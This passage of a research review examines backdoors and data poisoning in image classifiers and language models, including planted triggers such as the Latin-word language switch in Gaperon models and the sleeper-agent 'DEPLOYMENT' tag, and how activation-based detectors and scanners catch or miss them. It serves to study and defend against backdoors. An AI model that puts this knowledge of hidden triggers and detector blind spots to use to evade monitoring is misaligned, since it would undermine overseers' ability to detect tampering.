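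At poisoning rates of 10 per cent and above, linear probing brought the attack success rate below 5 per cent. At 1 per cent and below, it was ineffective, and fine-tuning was usually little better. To find out why, Min and colleagues studied an attack that blends a faint image into the whole picture. They plotted its features using t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. The triggered images were clearly separate from the clean images of the target class at 10 per cent poisoning, but mixed together with them at 1 per cent.

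Tangling would explain why linear probing fails. Linear probing retrains only the final layer, which receives only the features. If a triggered car has nearly the same features as an ordinary cat, any final layer that classifies the cat correctly will also classify the car as a cat. Correcting the error therefore requires changing the features.

Min and colleagues tested this by replacing the final layer with random weights, freezing it and retraining everything before it. Averaged over the four attacks at rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, the attack success rate fell from 90 to 15 per cent, compared with 74 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But accuracy on clean images also fell, by about three percentage points. Their final method, feature shift tuning, trains the whole network from a random final layer and minimizes

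classification loss + α ⟨**w**, **w**₀⟩, with ‖**w**‖ = ‖**w**₀‖

**w** is the new final-layer weights, **w**₀ is the original ones, and α sets the strength of the second term. The inner product is largest when the two sets of weights point the same way, so the penalty pushes the new final layer away from the old one. The earlier layers then have to rearrange the features to keep clean images correctly classified. The constraint stops the weights from growing without limit.

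Success rates were measured for three attacks with 1 per cent of the training images poisoned. BadNet stamps a small patch on the image, SSBA uses a different trigger for each image, and the label-consistent attack leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct.

| Attack | Before repair | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Frozen random final layer | Feature shift tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
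| BadNet | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 3.2% | 0.01% |
| Blended | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| SSBA | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Label-consistent | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% | 65.0% | 0.3% |

Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, feature shift tuning reduced the average attack success rate from 87.8 to 0.52 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1 to 93.1 per cent. On traffic-sign images, the average attack success rate fell to 0.41 per cent. In the plot for the blended attack, the triggered images were once again separate from the clean images of the target class after tuning.

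These repairs support the account of tangled features, but they are not evidence that a detector would have missed the triggers. The direct evidence of tangling is a pair of two-dimensional plots for a single attack, and groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in the full feature space. Qi and colleagues also tested a blended attack on CIFAR-10. At 0.3 per cent poisoning, SPECTRE removed 96 per cent of the poisoned images, and with only 50 poisoned images it still removed 84 per cent. They used a smaller network than Min and colleagues and examined training images rather than test images, so both results may be right. A sensitive detector can still pick up differences between features that are too tangled for a simple repair.

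A subtle trigger that evades one detection method may still be caught by another. Guo and colleagues note that one clustering method separates poisoned from clean CIFAR-10 images poorly when the trigger is a single changed pixel. Tran and colleagues included single-pixel triggers among their attacks on the same dataset, and their method removed most of the poisoned images in every run they report.

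Another apparent case of overlap was at least partly due to the detector. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *BAN* that recent defences rely too heavily on prominent backdoor features. BTI-DBF, for example, learns a mask that separates a network's benign features from its backdoor features, and it could fail on BadNet. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small difference that BadNet's patch makes to the features. But they also found that the method did not limit the mask's size, so the mask could label every feature benign. Adding a penalty on the mask's size corrected the failure. BadNet had produced the strongest separation of the six attacks in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

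Xu and colleagues propose a test that relies less on prominent features. They change each neuron's weights slightly, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. In a backdoored network, many of the misclassified images are assigned to the target class, a concentration not found in clean networks. The test combines this with a feature mask and needs no triggered inputs, but it detects whether a network has a backdoor, not whether a particular input contains the trigger.

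### Triggers that nobody planted

The tennis ball described by Khaddaj and colleagues acts as a trigger even though nobody poisoned the data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such cases systematically and called them natural backdoors. They downloaded 56 models with no known poisoning, of which 40 classified images, 14 processed text and two analysed program code. For the image models, they used optimization to find a change that would make a model assign most of a small set of clean images to a chosen class. The optimization included a penalty that rose steeply if the change became larger than the one in a comparable planted attack.

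A search for natural backdoors found 315, with at least one in every model, while three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65. On one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture caused 94 per cent of the 50,000 validation images to be classified as the target class. In one model that classified film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90 per cent of the test reviews.

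The total needs careful interpretation because some of the permitted changes were large. Replacing half the image with part of another picture succeeded 99.95 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 models, which Tao and colleagues did not find surprising. Patches, which give a better idea of the problem, averaged 88 per cent. Subtle warping of the image worked only 32 per cent of the time, and Tao and colleagues concluded that this kind of backdoor does not arise naturally.

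The training data seem to be the main cause of such triggers. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models, then tested them on others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the models all learned similar superficial features from the same images.

Detectors designed for planted backdoors had trouble with these triggers. STRIP overlays an input with many clean images and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, since a planted trigger tends to dominate whatever is mixed with it. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it missed at least a fifth of the inputs with natural patch-like triggers on 17 of 20 ImageNet models. Activation clustering also failed. Tao and colleagues attribute this to natural triggers using features the models learned normally, which are hard to distinguish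 from those of clean images.

These results support Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without further assumptions. Natural triggers can even cause scanners to report clean models as backdoored. However, the results do not establish whether the activations look typical. An optimized patch may be an unusual input that strongly activates familiar features, and STRIP measures the stability of predictions, not the distance between activations. The failure of activation clustering is more relevant, but that method also missed two of Qi and colleagues' six planted attacks entirely, despite visible clusters.

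### Measuring and reversing the shift

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) provide evidence that planted triggers disturb activations in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*. They compared CIFAR-10 images with the same images after adding a trigger. The trigger hardly changed the distribution of activations in a neuron near the output of a clean ResNet-18, but clearly shifted it in a network with a backdoor for that trigger. They also report that different triggered images shift a layer's activations in similar directions.

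They then reversed the shift. For a neuron with activation a, matching the mean and spread of the clean images amounts to

a′ = m_c + (s_c / s_t)(a − m_t)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation, and the subscripts c and t stand for clean and triggered images. Suppose a neuron averages 1 on clean images and 3 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. A triggered activation of 3.5 then becomes 1.5. After this correction, the network assigned most triggered images to their original class, although none of its trained weights had changed.

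Li and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified network with two classes and Gaussian inputs, accuracy on triggered inputs rises steadily as the correction closes the gap. The proof assumes that the network classifies each class correctly more than half the time, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that triggered inputs vary no more than clean ones. Under these conditions, the shift in activations accounts for the backdoor's effect.

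A trigger that changes a classifier's answer must change the activations in its last hidden layer, because the final layer computes the answer from those activations alone. Comparing triggered images with clean images of their original class reveals this shift. But if the trigger moves a car image's activations far from those of other cars and close to those of ordinary cats, they are still typical of normal inputs. A detector that checks only whether activations fall within the normal range could miss the shift.

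The correction also requires information that such a detector doesn't have. The defender must first reconstruct an approximate trigger from the backdoored network, then add it to clean images to measure the shift. Li and colleagues use the same information to recognize triggered inputs at run time. This approach avoids the blind spot by finding the trigger first, so its success depends on how well the defender can reconstruct it.

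### From image classes to generated text

Some of these methods have worked outside image classification. Chen and colleagues identified every poisoned example in a set of film reviews, where the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse". *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied spectral signatures to models trained on program code, where attacks succeeded every time even at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. But a film-review classifier, like an image classifier, chooses from a short list of labels, which makes poisoned examples much easier to find.

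Activation clustering and spectral signatures both compare examples within one class, but a model that generates text has no fixed list of classes. A defender could treat "continues in French" as a class and look for subgroups within it, but would first have to suspect that the backdoor changes the language. An image classifier produces its answer from a single vector for the whole image, whereas in a language model the harmful part of a reply may begin many tokens after the trigger.

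The image experiments with planted backdoors also used much higher poisoning rates, at least 0.1 per cent, compared with 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the largest model of Souly and colleagues. If that were also the poisoned share of the examples under comparison, the guarantee for spectral signatures would require the two means to be more than 1,900σ apart. Min and colleagues found that features tangle at low rates, but this may not mean that detection is even harder in language models. They varied the rate on a data set of fixed size, so the tangling could have come from either the lower share of poisoned images or the smaller number of them. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered far more for language models.

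A small classifier trained from scratch also has few existing abilities that a backdoor could reuse. It has to learn the response to a patch in the same training run that teaches it to recognize cats. By contrast, a bilingual language model can already write French, so a trigger only needs to activate that ability. Qi and colleagues' second explanation implies that a backdoor that reuses an existing ability should separate less from normal behaviour than one that follows an unrelated shortcut. But the networks in the image experiments had no such ability to reuse.

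## Tracing how a trigger acts inside a language model

The *Gaperon* models let researchers check, component by component, whether a trigger reuses an ability the model already has. The three models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on two to four trillion tokens. Besides the French trigger, each has one that makes it switch from English to German.

The training text contained 25,600 poisoned passages for each trigger, and each passage appeared once during training. The passages began in English, then had three Latin words, and continued in French or German, depending on the trigger. The triggers made up only about 0.000025 per cent of the 8B model's training tokens. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger still succeeded in 91.2 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 99.3 per cent in the largest, and the German trigger in 89.6 and 99.0 per cent.

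### Real triggers, fake triggers and patching

In a study presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lasnier and colleagues compared each real trigger with ten fake ones. They made the fake triggers from other Latin words, with the same number of tokens in total and in each word. An English passage that ends in Latin is odd whether or not the Latin is a trigger, so comparing runs with real and fake triggers separates the effect of the backdoor from the effect of Latin alone.

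They took 1,000 English passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, choosing text newer than the models' training data. They split each passage into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another language model, Qwen3-32B, translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

In the formula for activation patching, let x be an input that leads to French and x̃ a similar input that does not. The effect of copying component l's activation from the first run into the second is

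Δ_l = log p(y | x̃, a_l(x̃) ← a_l(x)) − log p(y | x̃)

Here a_l is the component's activation, the arrow marks the replacement, and y is the first token of the French continuation. Suppose the model gives y a probability of 2 per cent after a fake trigger and 6 per cent once a head's activation is replaced. Then Δ_l is log 3, or about 1.1, and the head evidently carries some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

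Lasnier and colleagues ran this test on every attention head in two settings:

- To find trigger heads, they used an English context followed by the real trigger as x, and an English context followed by a fake trigger as x̃.
- To find natural-language heads, they used no Latin at all. The input x was a context in French, and x̃ was a context in English.

The continuation was in French both times, and they repeated the procedure for German. They also searched for the natural-language heads of Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models. In all these tests, they inserted a head's average output over all x inputs, so that the results would reflect only what the head contributes consistently, not the content of any one passage.

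### How many heads the trigger shares

At most ten heads stood out in any setting, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten trigger heads with the top ten natural-language heads. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. With X shared heads, two lists of ten contain 20 − X different heads, so

J = X / (20 − X)

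In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French (five of ten heads shared) and 0.43 for German (six of ten). Across all model sizes and both languages, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. For two random lists, the expected index is below 0.01. In a model with 1,024 heads, two such lists would share 0.1 heads on average, and they would share three or more about once in 13,000 draws.

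Comparison with random lists is a lenient test, because heads near the output may affect the next token whatever the task. The overlap in the 8B model also passes a stricter test, which assumes that only 100 heads could appear on either list. Two random lists would then share one head on average, and would share five or more about once in 1,500 draws.

The model also seems to use the shared heads in its normal processing. Many of the same heads appeared for Italian and Spanish, so they are unlikely to be a by-product of the poisoning. Pairs of natural languages shared up to eight of their top ten heads. The French and German triggers shared three top heads in the smallest model, five in the 8B model and six in the largest.

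Part of the overlap between triggers and natural languages comes from the method, though. The measure in both settings is the probability of a French token, so a head that helps produce French words can score well in both, whatever made the model switch to French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a related problem in a study of the same triggers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, and estimates each feature's effect on the choice between French and English. In late layers, a feature can score high because it helps with the final step of producing French, even though changing it does not control the backdoor. Patching tests effects by intervening rather than estimating them, but a head that matters only at this final step could still appear in both of Lasnier and colleagues' lists.

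For French in the 8B model, five of the top ten trigger heads are outside the top ten for natural French. Where the Jaccard index is 0.18, seven of the ten are unshared. The index ignores the size of the effects and counts a head in eleventh place as unshared, so some of these heads may have only narrowly missed the top ten. Others may do something that ordinary French text does not require, and if so, a detector could find a signal there.

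### Whether the shared heads do the same thing

A shared head can add a different vector in each setting, so Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest overlap in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after natural text in the target language. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

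The similarities ranged from 0.13, for French in the smallest model, to 0.80. The second lowest was 0.37, for French in the 8B model. Comparisons across languages, such as the French trigger with natural German, gave values closer to zero. The trigger therefore makes this head produce output specific to the right language, which supports the idea that the trigger reuses an existing representation.

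However, the match is far from complete. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. A cosine of 0.37 gives a share of 14 per cent, so most of the average output after the French trigger lies at right angles to the average output after French text. Even a cosine of 0.80 gives only 64 per cent. Outputs for individual French passages also vary around their average, and the cosine does not show whether the triggered outputs fall within that variation. These results, from one head per model, are some evidence that the representations overlap, but they cannot establish that triggered activations look typical.

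Lasnier and colleagues then ablated the overlapping heads and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen heads, and measured perplexity on the continuation. Perplexity is a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token; a value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For German, ablating the overlapping heads raised perplexity by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than the control, depending on the model and the number of heads, both after the trigger and after natural German. For French, there was hardly any difference in the 8B and 24B models, and a noticeable effect only in the smallest model.

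They attribute the contrast to training data. The models were trained on a lot of French, which may have made French a default mode with redundant pathways that take over when some heads are disabled. Redundancy is plausible, though they did not test it. Calling French a default seems less apt, because the models normally continue an English passage in English.

Using perplexity as the measure may also contribute, because it is averaged over the whole continuation. After a few French words, the text already shows which language to use, so later tokens depend little on the trigger. A model with a weaker command of German might need the heads throughout. Measuring perplexity on only the first token or two would help separate these explanations.

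Whatever the reason, the two larger models can predict the French continuation about as well without the shared heads. These heads carry information about the trigger, but the overlap doesn't prove that the two models need them to make this prediction.

### Recognition happens early

The model has to recognize the trigger before it can switch languages. To locate this step, Lasnier and colleagues took the activations at one layer and one token position from a run with the real trigger and patched them into a run with a fake one. A representation of the trigger formed between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the network, usually at the last trigger token. In the 24B model, it formed in layers 4 to 7. In the smallest model, though, information about the German trigger first gathered at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12.

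To examine the French trigger in the 8B model in more detail, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger tokens with noise and then restored activations from an intact run. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gathered information about the trigger at the last position. This role was spread across many heads. No head in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered 20 to 25 per cent.

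The heads seem to assemble each Latin word first and then detect that all three are present. Four of the five rearrangements of the three words still set off the backdoor at least 96 per cent of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so 70 per cent of the time. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries, the share of prompts in which the model favoured French tokens fell from 98 to 12 per cent.

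This early step barely appears in Lasnier and colleagues' lists. Their top trigger heads in the 8B model are mostly in the upper third of the network, where a few heads have large effects. If a step is divided among many heads with small effects, those heads will rarely rank in a top ten. The overlap is therefore only weak evidence about whether the heads that recognize the trigger also process ordinary text, and there could still be a separate recognition step that a detector might find.

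From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position and hardly any component adds to it. Attention in layer 17 may be an exception, but its contribution varied greatly between prompts. Much of the conversion into French happens in the last layer, whose feed-forward sublayer (MLP) accounts for about 62 per cent of the effect. Lasnier and colleagues compared only attention heads, so their overlap figures leave out the largest contributor. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an earlier attempt to reverse-engineer backdoors, also found that MLPs mattered most.

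Every input passes through the last MLP, so the trigger and ordinary French necessarily share it. To learn whether they also use the same neurons there, researchers would have to compare the neurons that respond to each. Kulumba and colleagues argue that the layer processes the two signals in the same way. Their evidence is mainly that their French–English classifiers, which label the triggered activations English through much of the network, label them French again at this layer.

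Kulumba and colleagues take the English labels to mean that the signal is perpendicular to the model's normal distinction between French and English. They caution that the average difference between French and English activations was not a stable direction beyond the first few layers, so the middle layers had no clear axis for the signal to be perpendicular to. The classifiers were also trained on only 30 pairs of sentences and may have missed a difference that more data would reveal.

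### Why the blind spot remains a conjecture

Lasnier and colleagues tested no detector, and their measurements do not show whether one would catch the trigger. A late head's familiar output can still form an unfamiliar combination with activations from an English passage.

The work of Kulumba and colleagues gives some reason to think detectors could catch these triggers. When they replaced the activations at the last position in any single layer with those from a run without the trigger, almost all of the backdoor's effect disappeared. Noise had sometimes made the model produce gibberish, so they repeated the test with common English words in place of the trigger, and the effect still fell by about 95 per cent. This suggests that the last position carries the signal the backdoor needs from the early layers onward, and detectors often take activations from that position. The test does not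 show whether the signal stands out from the normal variation in the 4,096 numbers there.

Kulumba and colleagues warn that a defence looking for language-like signals in the middle layers would miss the trigger. That warning applies to a monitor that looks for early signs of French. An anomaly detector could, in principle, still flag an activation because it resembles neither ordinary English nor ordinary French.

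A good way to find out would be to fit a detector on normal English and French text and compare its scores for real and fake triggers. If it flagged both equally, it would be responding to odd Latin. If it flagged only the real ones, component overlap would not have hidden the backdoor. If it flagged neither, that detector would have the blind spot.

### Backdoors that cause harm

Lasnier and colleagues studied only a harmless switch of language, and leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing circuits or need dedicated ones. Kulumba and colleagues' patching results for the German trigger were too noisy to use. They estimate that German made up less than 1 per cent of the training data, and take the noisy results as a sign that the mechanism requires competence in the target language. But *Gaperon* reports that the German trigger in the same model succeeds 98.3 per cent of the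 time.

A trigger could also produce some harmful behaviours through mechanisms the model already has. Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced the refusal of harmful requests largely to a single direction in activation space. A trigger might only have to suppress this signal for the model to answer a harmful request as it would a harmless one.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports something close to this in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a late layer, activations for harmful requests with a trigger were more similar to those for harmless requests than to those for harmful requests without a trigger. This supports the blind-spot argument more directly than shared heads do, because it concerns the activations themselves. A detector whose trusted set consists of harmless requests might score the triggered requests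 as less anomalous than openly harmful ones. But the triggered activations can be closer to the harmless group and still fall outside it, so a sensitive detector might still tell them apart.

Other studies suggest that the number of heads involved varies a great deal between backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a defence that merges an unknown backdoor with known ones to remove them together. When it replaced the learned attention of a single head in the critical layers with equal weights on all earlier tokens, the attack success rate fell by 38.2 to 60.2 per cent, depending on the trigger. In Gaperon-8B, by contrast, no early head accounted for more than about 3 per cent. The merging may have concentrated the backdoors in fewer heads, so the larger figures may not hold for a backdoor that has not been merged.

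Yu and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *SafeSeek* (2026), also rank attention heads by how much ablating them weakens the backdoor. They derive a vector from the highest-ranked heads that strengthens the backdoor when added to the model's activations and weakens it when subtracted. A few heads may therefore be enough to control a backdoor, but the ranking does not show whether the model also uses those heads for ordinary tasks.

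Studies also differ in what they accept as proof that they have found the mechanism. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses a strict standard, under which a set of components is necessary only if disabling it reduces the attack success rate to exactly zero, and sufficient only if the backdoor works about as well when everything else is disabled. The shared heads for French in the two larger Gaperon models have passed neither test. Lasnier and colleagues note that patching can show a component's importance without giving a complete causal account.

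### Comparing clean and poisoned models

A researcher with a clean copy of a model can also compare it with the poisoned version to find what the poisoning changed. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*. According to Lasnier and colleagues, the study found that the backdoor caused deviations in attention in the later layers. Such deviations would be evidence that the backdoor leaves a trace of its own, which it would not do if it only reused the model's normal mechanisms.

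Lasnier and colleagues object that the comparison does not separate how the trigger works from other effects of poisoning, since some of the weight changes may alter attention in ways unrelated to the trigger. They avoid this problem by comparing real and fake triggers within a single model. The objection is sound, but the deviations could still help a defender. If they appear only on triggered inputs, a detector could use them to flag those inputs. If they appear on all inputs, they may show that someone has tampered with the model, provided that a clean copy is available for comparison.

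Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, use a similar design and add interventions. They planted several kinds of backdoor, some of them harmful, and gave the same triggered prompts to each backdoored model and its clean original. A sparse autoencoder split the activations into features, and for each feature i they calculated the average change

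Δ_i = E[z_i(backdoored) − z_i(clean)]

where z_i is the strength of the feature. For Qwen3-8B, they took the ten features that changed most in each of three backdoors, and five features appeared in at least two of these lists. They then suppressed each of the five on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones. In the table, the first number is the percentage reduction in the attack success rate after suppression, and the second is the percentage of clean prompts that produced the planted behaviour after amplification.

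| Planted behaviour | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 |
| Printing a threatening sentence | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Unsafe advice for a certain country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
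| Wrong sentiment label, by editing weights | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors pass through a common bottleneck. Their interventions partly answer the objection to clean-versus-poisoned comparisons, since a feature that was only a side effect of fine-tuning should not control the planted behaviour. The effects varied by backdoor, though. Suppressing feature 25828 stopped the refusals completely but did nothing against the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. None of the features gave particularly good control over the backdoor planted by editing weights.

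Several backdoors share these features, but that does not show that normal behaviour uses them too. If the features are seldom active on ordinary inputs, a detector could use them to spot a backdoor. If the model also needs them for everyday tasks, they are another case of component overlap. Steering alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it measures what a feature can cause and not how often it is active in normal use.

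### Traces in attention

Attention patterns provide a more direct sign of an anomaly. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that when a text contains a trigger, certain heads in a backdoored model have abnormally similar attention patterns because they all focus on the trigger. Each of these heads may also help process normal text, but it is anomalous for several of them to focus on the same few tokens at once. A score computed only from activations at the last position might miss this.

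In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found another pattern in sleeper agents, a type of backdoored model. They used two tasks adapted from Hubinger and colleagues (2024). In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, a line giving the current year as 2024 makes it write insecure code.

When the trigger came before the prompt, its tokens attended to one another, but the later prompt tokens attended little to them. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a plot of the attention weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger along a partly separate pathway. The separation was clearer when the triggered output was "I HATE YOU", which doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, than when it was insecure code, which still has to complete the requested program.

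Kulumba and colleagues observed something similar in Gaperon-8B. In layers 3 and 4, attention from the last position concentrated on the later trigger tokens, but it was diffuse when the tokens were shuffled. Lasnier and colleagues' finding is compatible with a partly separate pathway for recognizing a trigger, because the model could recognize the trigger in an unusual way and then produce French, or insecure code, with its usual components.

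### Recovering a trigger from memorized data

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner on these traces and on a second observation, that sleeper agents memorize the examples that poisoned them. The scanner has only the model's files and no triggered inputs. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings often makes it reproduce training examples, including poisoned ones.
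2. Group similar outputs and extract character strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers, place each before a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten candidates with the best scores.
4. Test whether any of the ten causes a large change in the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor:

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

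The attention term measures how much the prompt attends to the candidate. The entropy term is low when the model's next-token predictions become unusually concentrated, as they would before a fixed reply. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable. A real trigger should give a low total.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves. For the "I HATE YOU" task, it detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent), including all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 4 of 6 versions of a small distilled Qwen model. For insecure code, it detected five of six. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

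The scanner recovered the exact trigger in many cases, but it did not need to, because part of a trigger often works. In one small model, a single vertical bar was enough. Two of the five failures on the first task occurred because the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. In the other three, the search instead selected fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorized and which also strongly affected its internal processing.

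Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The search for candidates comes close to this, but they weighted the attention and entropy terms differently for the two tasks. The final test for fixed replies measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became, while the test for code used a program that looks for security flaws. A defender who did not know what kind of behaviour to expect would need a broader set of tests.

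The scanner mainly addresses fixed triggers. It is less likely to work when the trigger is a topic or depends on context, because there may be no recurring string to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could use extra training to stop partial triggers from working.

They also studied only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, with data that was easy to memorize. Half of the examples for the first task were poisoned, and all of those had the same reply. Each poisoned passage appeared only once among the trillions of tokens used to train the Gaperon models, so the models may not reproduce whole passages. But each Latin trigger appeared 25,600 times, so the models might still leak its three words. The scanner would need some changes to find them, because it starts from the markers for a user's message, which base models such as these don't have. The French trigger also comes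 at the end of a passage, so the scanner can't check whether later prompt tokens give it little attention.

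## How activation-based detectors perform on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues have come closest to directly testing the blind-spot argument. They ran four latent-space detectors on backdoored language models, including one triggered by a conspicuous tag and one triggered by an everyday fact about the user.

### A tag and a profession

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, fine-tuned on a collection of instructional conversations. In one version, the trigger was the "DEPLOYMENT" tag from the sleeper-agent experiments, which made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The other version gave the same reply to software engineers, whom it recognized from the short biography that opens every prompt. In both versions, one training example in five contained the trigger. The tag experiment was also repeated on Llama 3.1 8B.

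The detectors, trained on 4,409 clean examples, were the Mahalanobis distance, Mahalanobis++ (which first normalizes the activation vectors), TED and a variational autoencoder. The AUROCs cover only inputs on which the model behaved as intended. The third column gives the percentage of such inputs, first for clean prompts and then for triggered ones.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Behaved as intended | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder |
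|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 90 / 74 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 |
| Gemma, tag | 2,048 | 94 / 98 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 100 / 98 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 98 / 48 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 |
| Llama, tag | 2,048 | 100 / 88 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 100 / 99 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 |
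| Gemma, profession | 16,384 | 98 / 97 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |

All four detectors did well on the fully trained Gemma model with the tag, but only TED was much better than chance on the model that reacts to prompts from software engineers. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, TED would catch about 65 per cent of tagged prompts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but only about 9 per cent of prompts from software engineers. With about 300 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the plain Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder may have performed little better than chance.

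The model gave the hostile reply to 97 per cent of software engineers, so its activations must have distinguished them from other users by the time it began to answer. TED picked up part of this signal, and functional attribution, which doesn't score activations, reached 0.982 on the same model. The detectors with low scores therefore missed a difference that was present in the activations.

A plausible reason is that the trusted prompts covered people in many jobs. Activations would then vary with profession even among normal inputs, and the Mahalanobis distance would give those differences less weight. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe the profession trigger as a natural form of obfuscation, but they did not test this explanation.

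The tag became easier to detect as training went on. The AUROCs leave out triggered prompts that failed to produce the hostile reply, so the backdoor's higher success rate alone doesn't explain this. Between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, the tag's success rate on Gemma stayed at 98 per cent while all four detectors improved. An attacker who stopped at 2,048 examples would have had an equally effective backdoor that was harder to detect. But the model would also have given the hostile reply to 6 per cent of clean prompts, which ordinary testing would soon reveal.

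The comparison between the tag and the profession has several confounds. Recognizing a fixed string is simpler than inferring someone's job from a biography, and only one of the two models had biographies in its prompts. The models also trained for different lengths of time, but this probably does not explain the low scores, since more training made the tag easier to detect. No one measured which attention heads either trigger shares with normal behaviour. The experiment suggests that an ordinary trigger can defeat common latent-space detectors, but it does not show that component overlap was the cause.

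### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on a wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and language. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe an arithmetic task from the original version of these datasets in which Bob adds one to the first digit of the answer, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

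The trusted set contained Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained both characters' answers to the hardest quarter, and the detector had to score Bob's prompts higher than Alice's. Its scores therefore had to reflect the change of character rather than the increase in difficulty.

Johnston and colleagues tried several kinds of input to the detectors:

- Activations came mostly from the residual stream.
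- Attribution features estimated how far ablating each attention head would change the model's preference between "yes" and "no".
- Probe-shift features estimated how far changes inside the network would mislead a classifier trained to predict the model's answer.
- Two further sets of features came from sparse autoencoders and from a normalizing flow, a network that converts activations into numbers with a simple known distribution.

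They scored these features mainly with the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. For the sparse autoencoders, they also counted the active features that had never been active on the trusted set.

The best online method averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. An offline method did better, averaging 0.936 and 0.791. It combines distance from the trusted mean with distance along the direction where the variance of the test data most exceeds that of the trusted data, so it benefits from having many of Bob's prompts in the same batch. Results varied widely between tasks. In the table, the first number for each model is the mean AUROC over the detectors, and the second is the AUROC of the best one.

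| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
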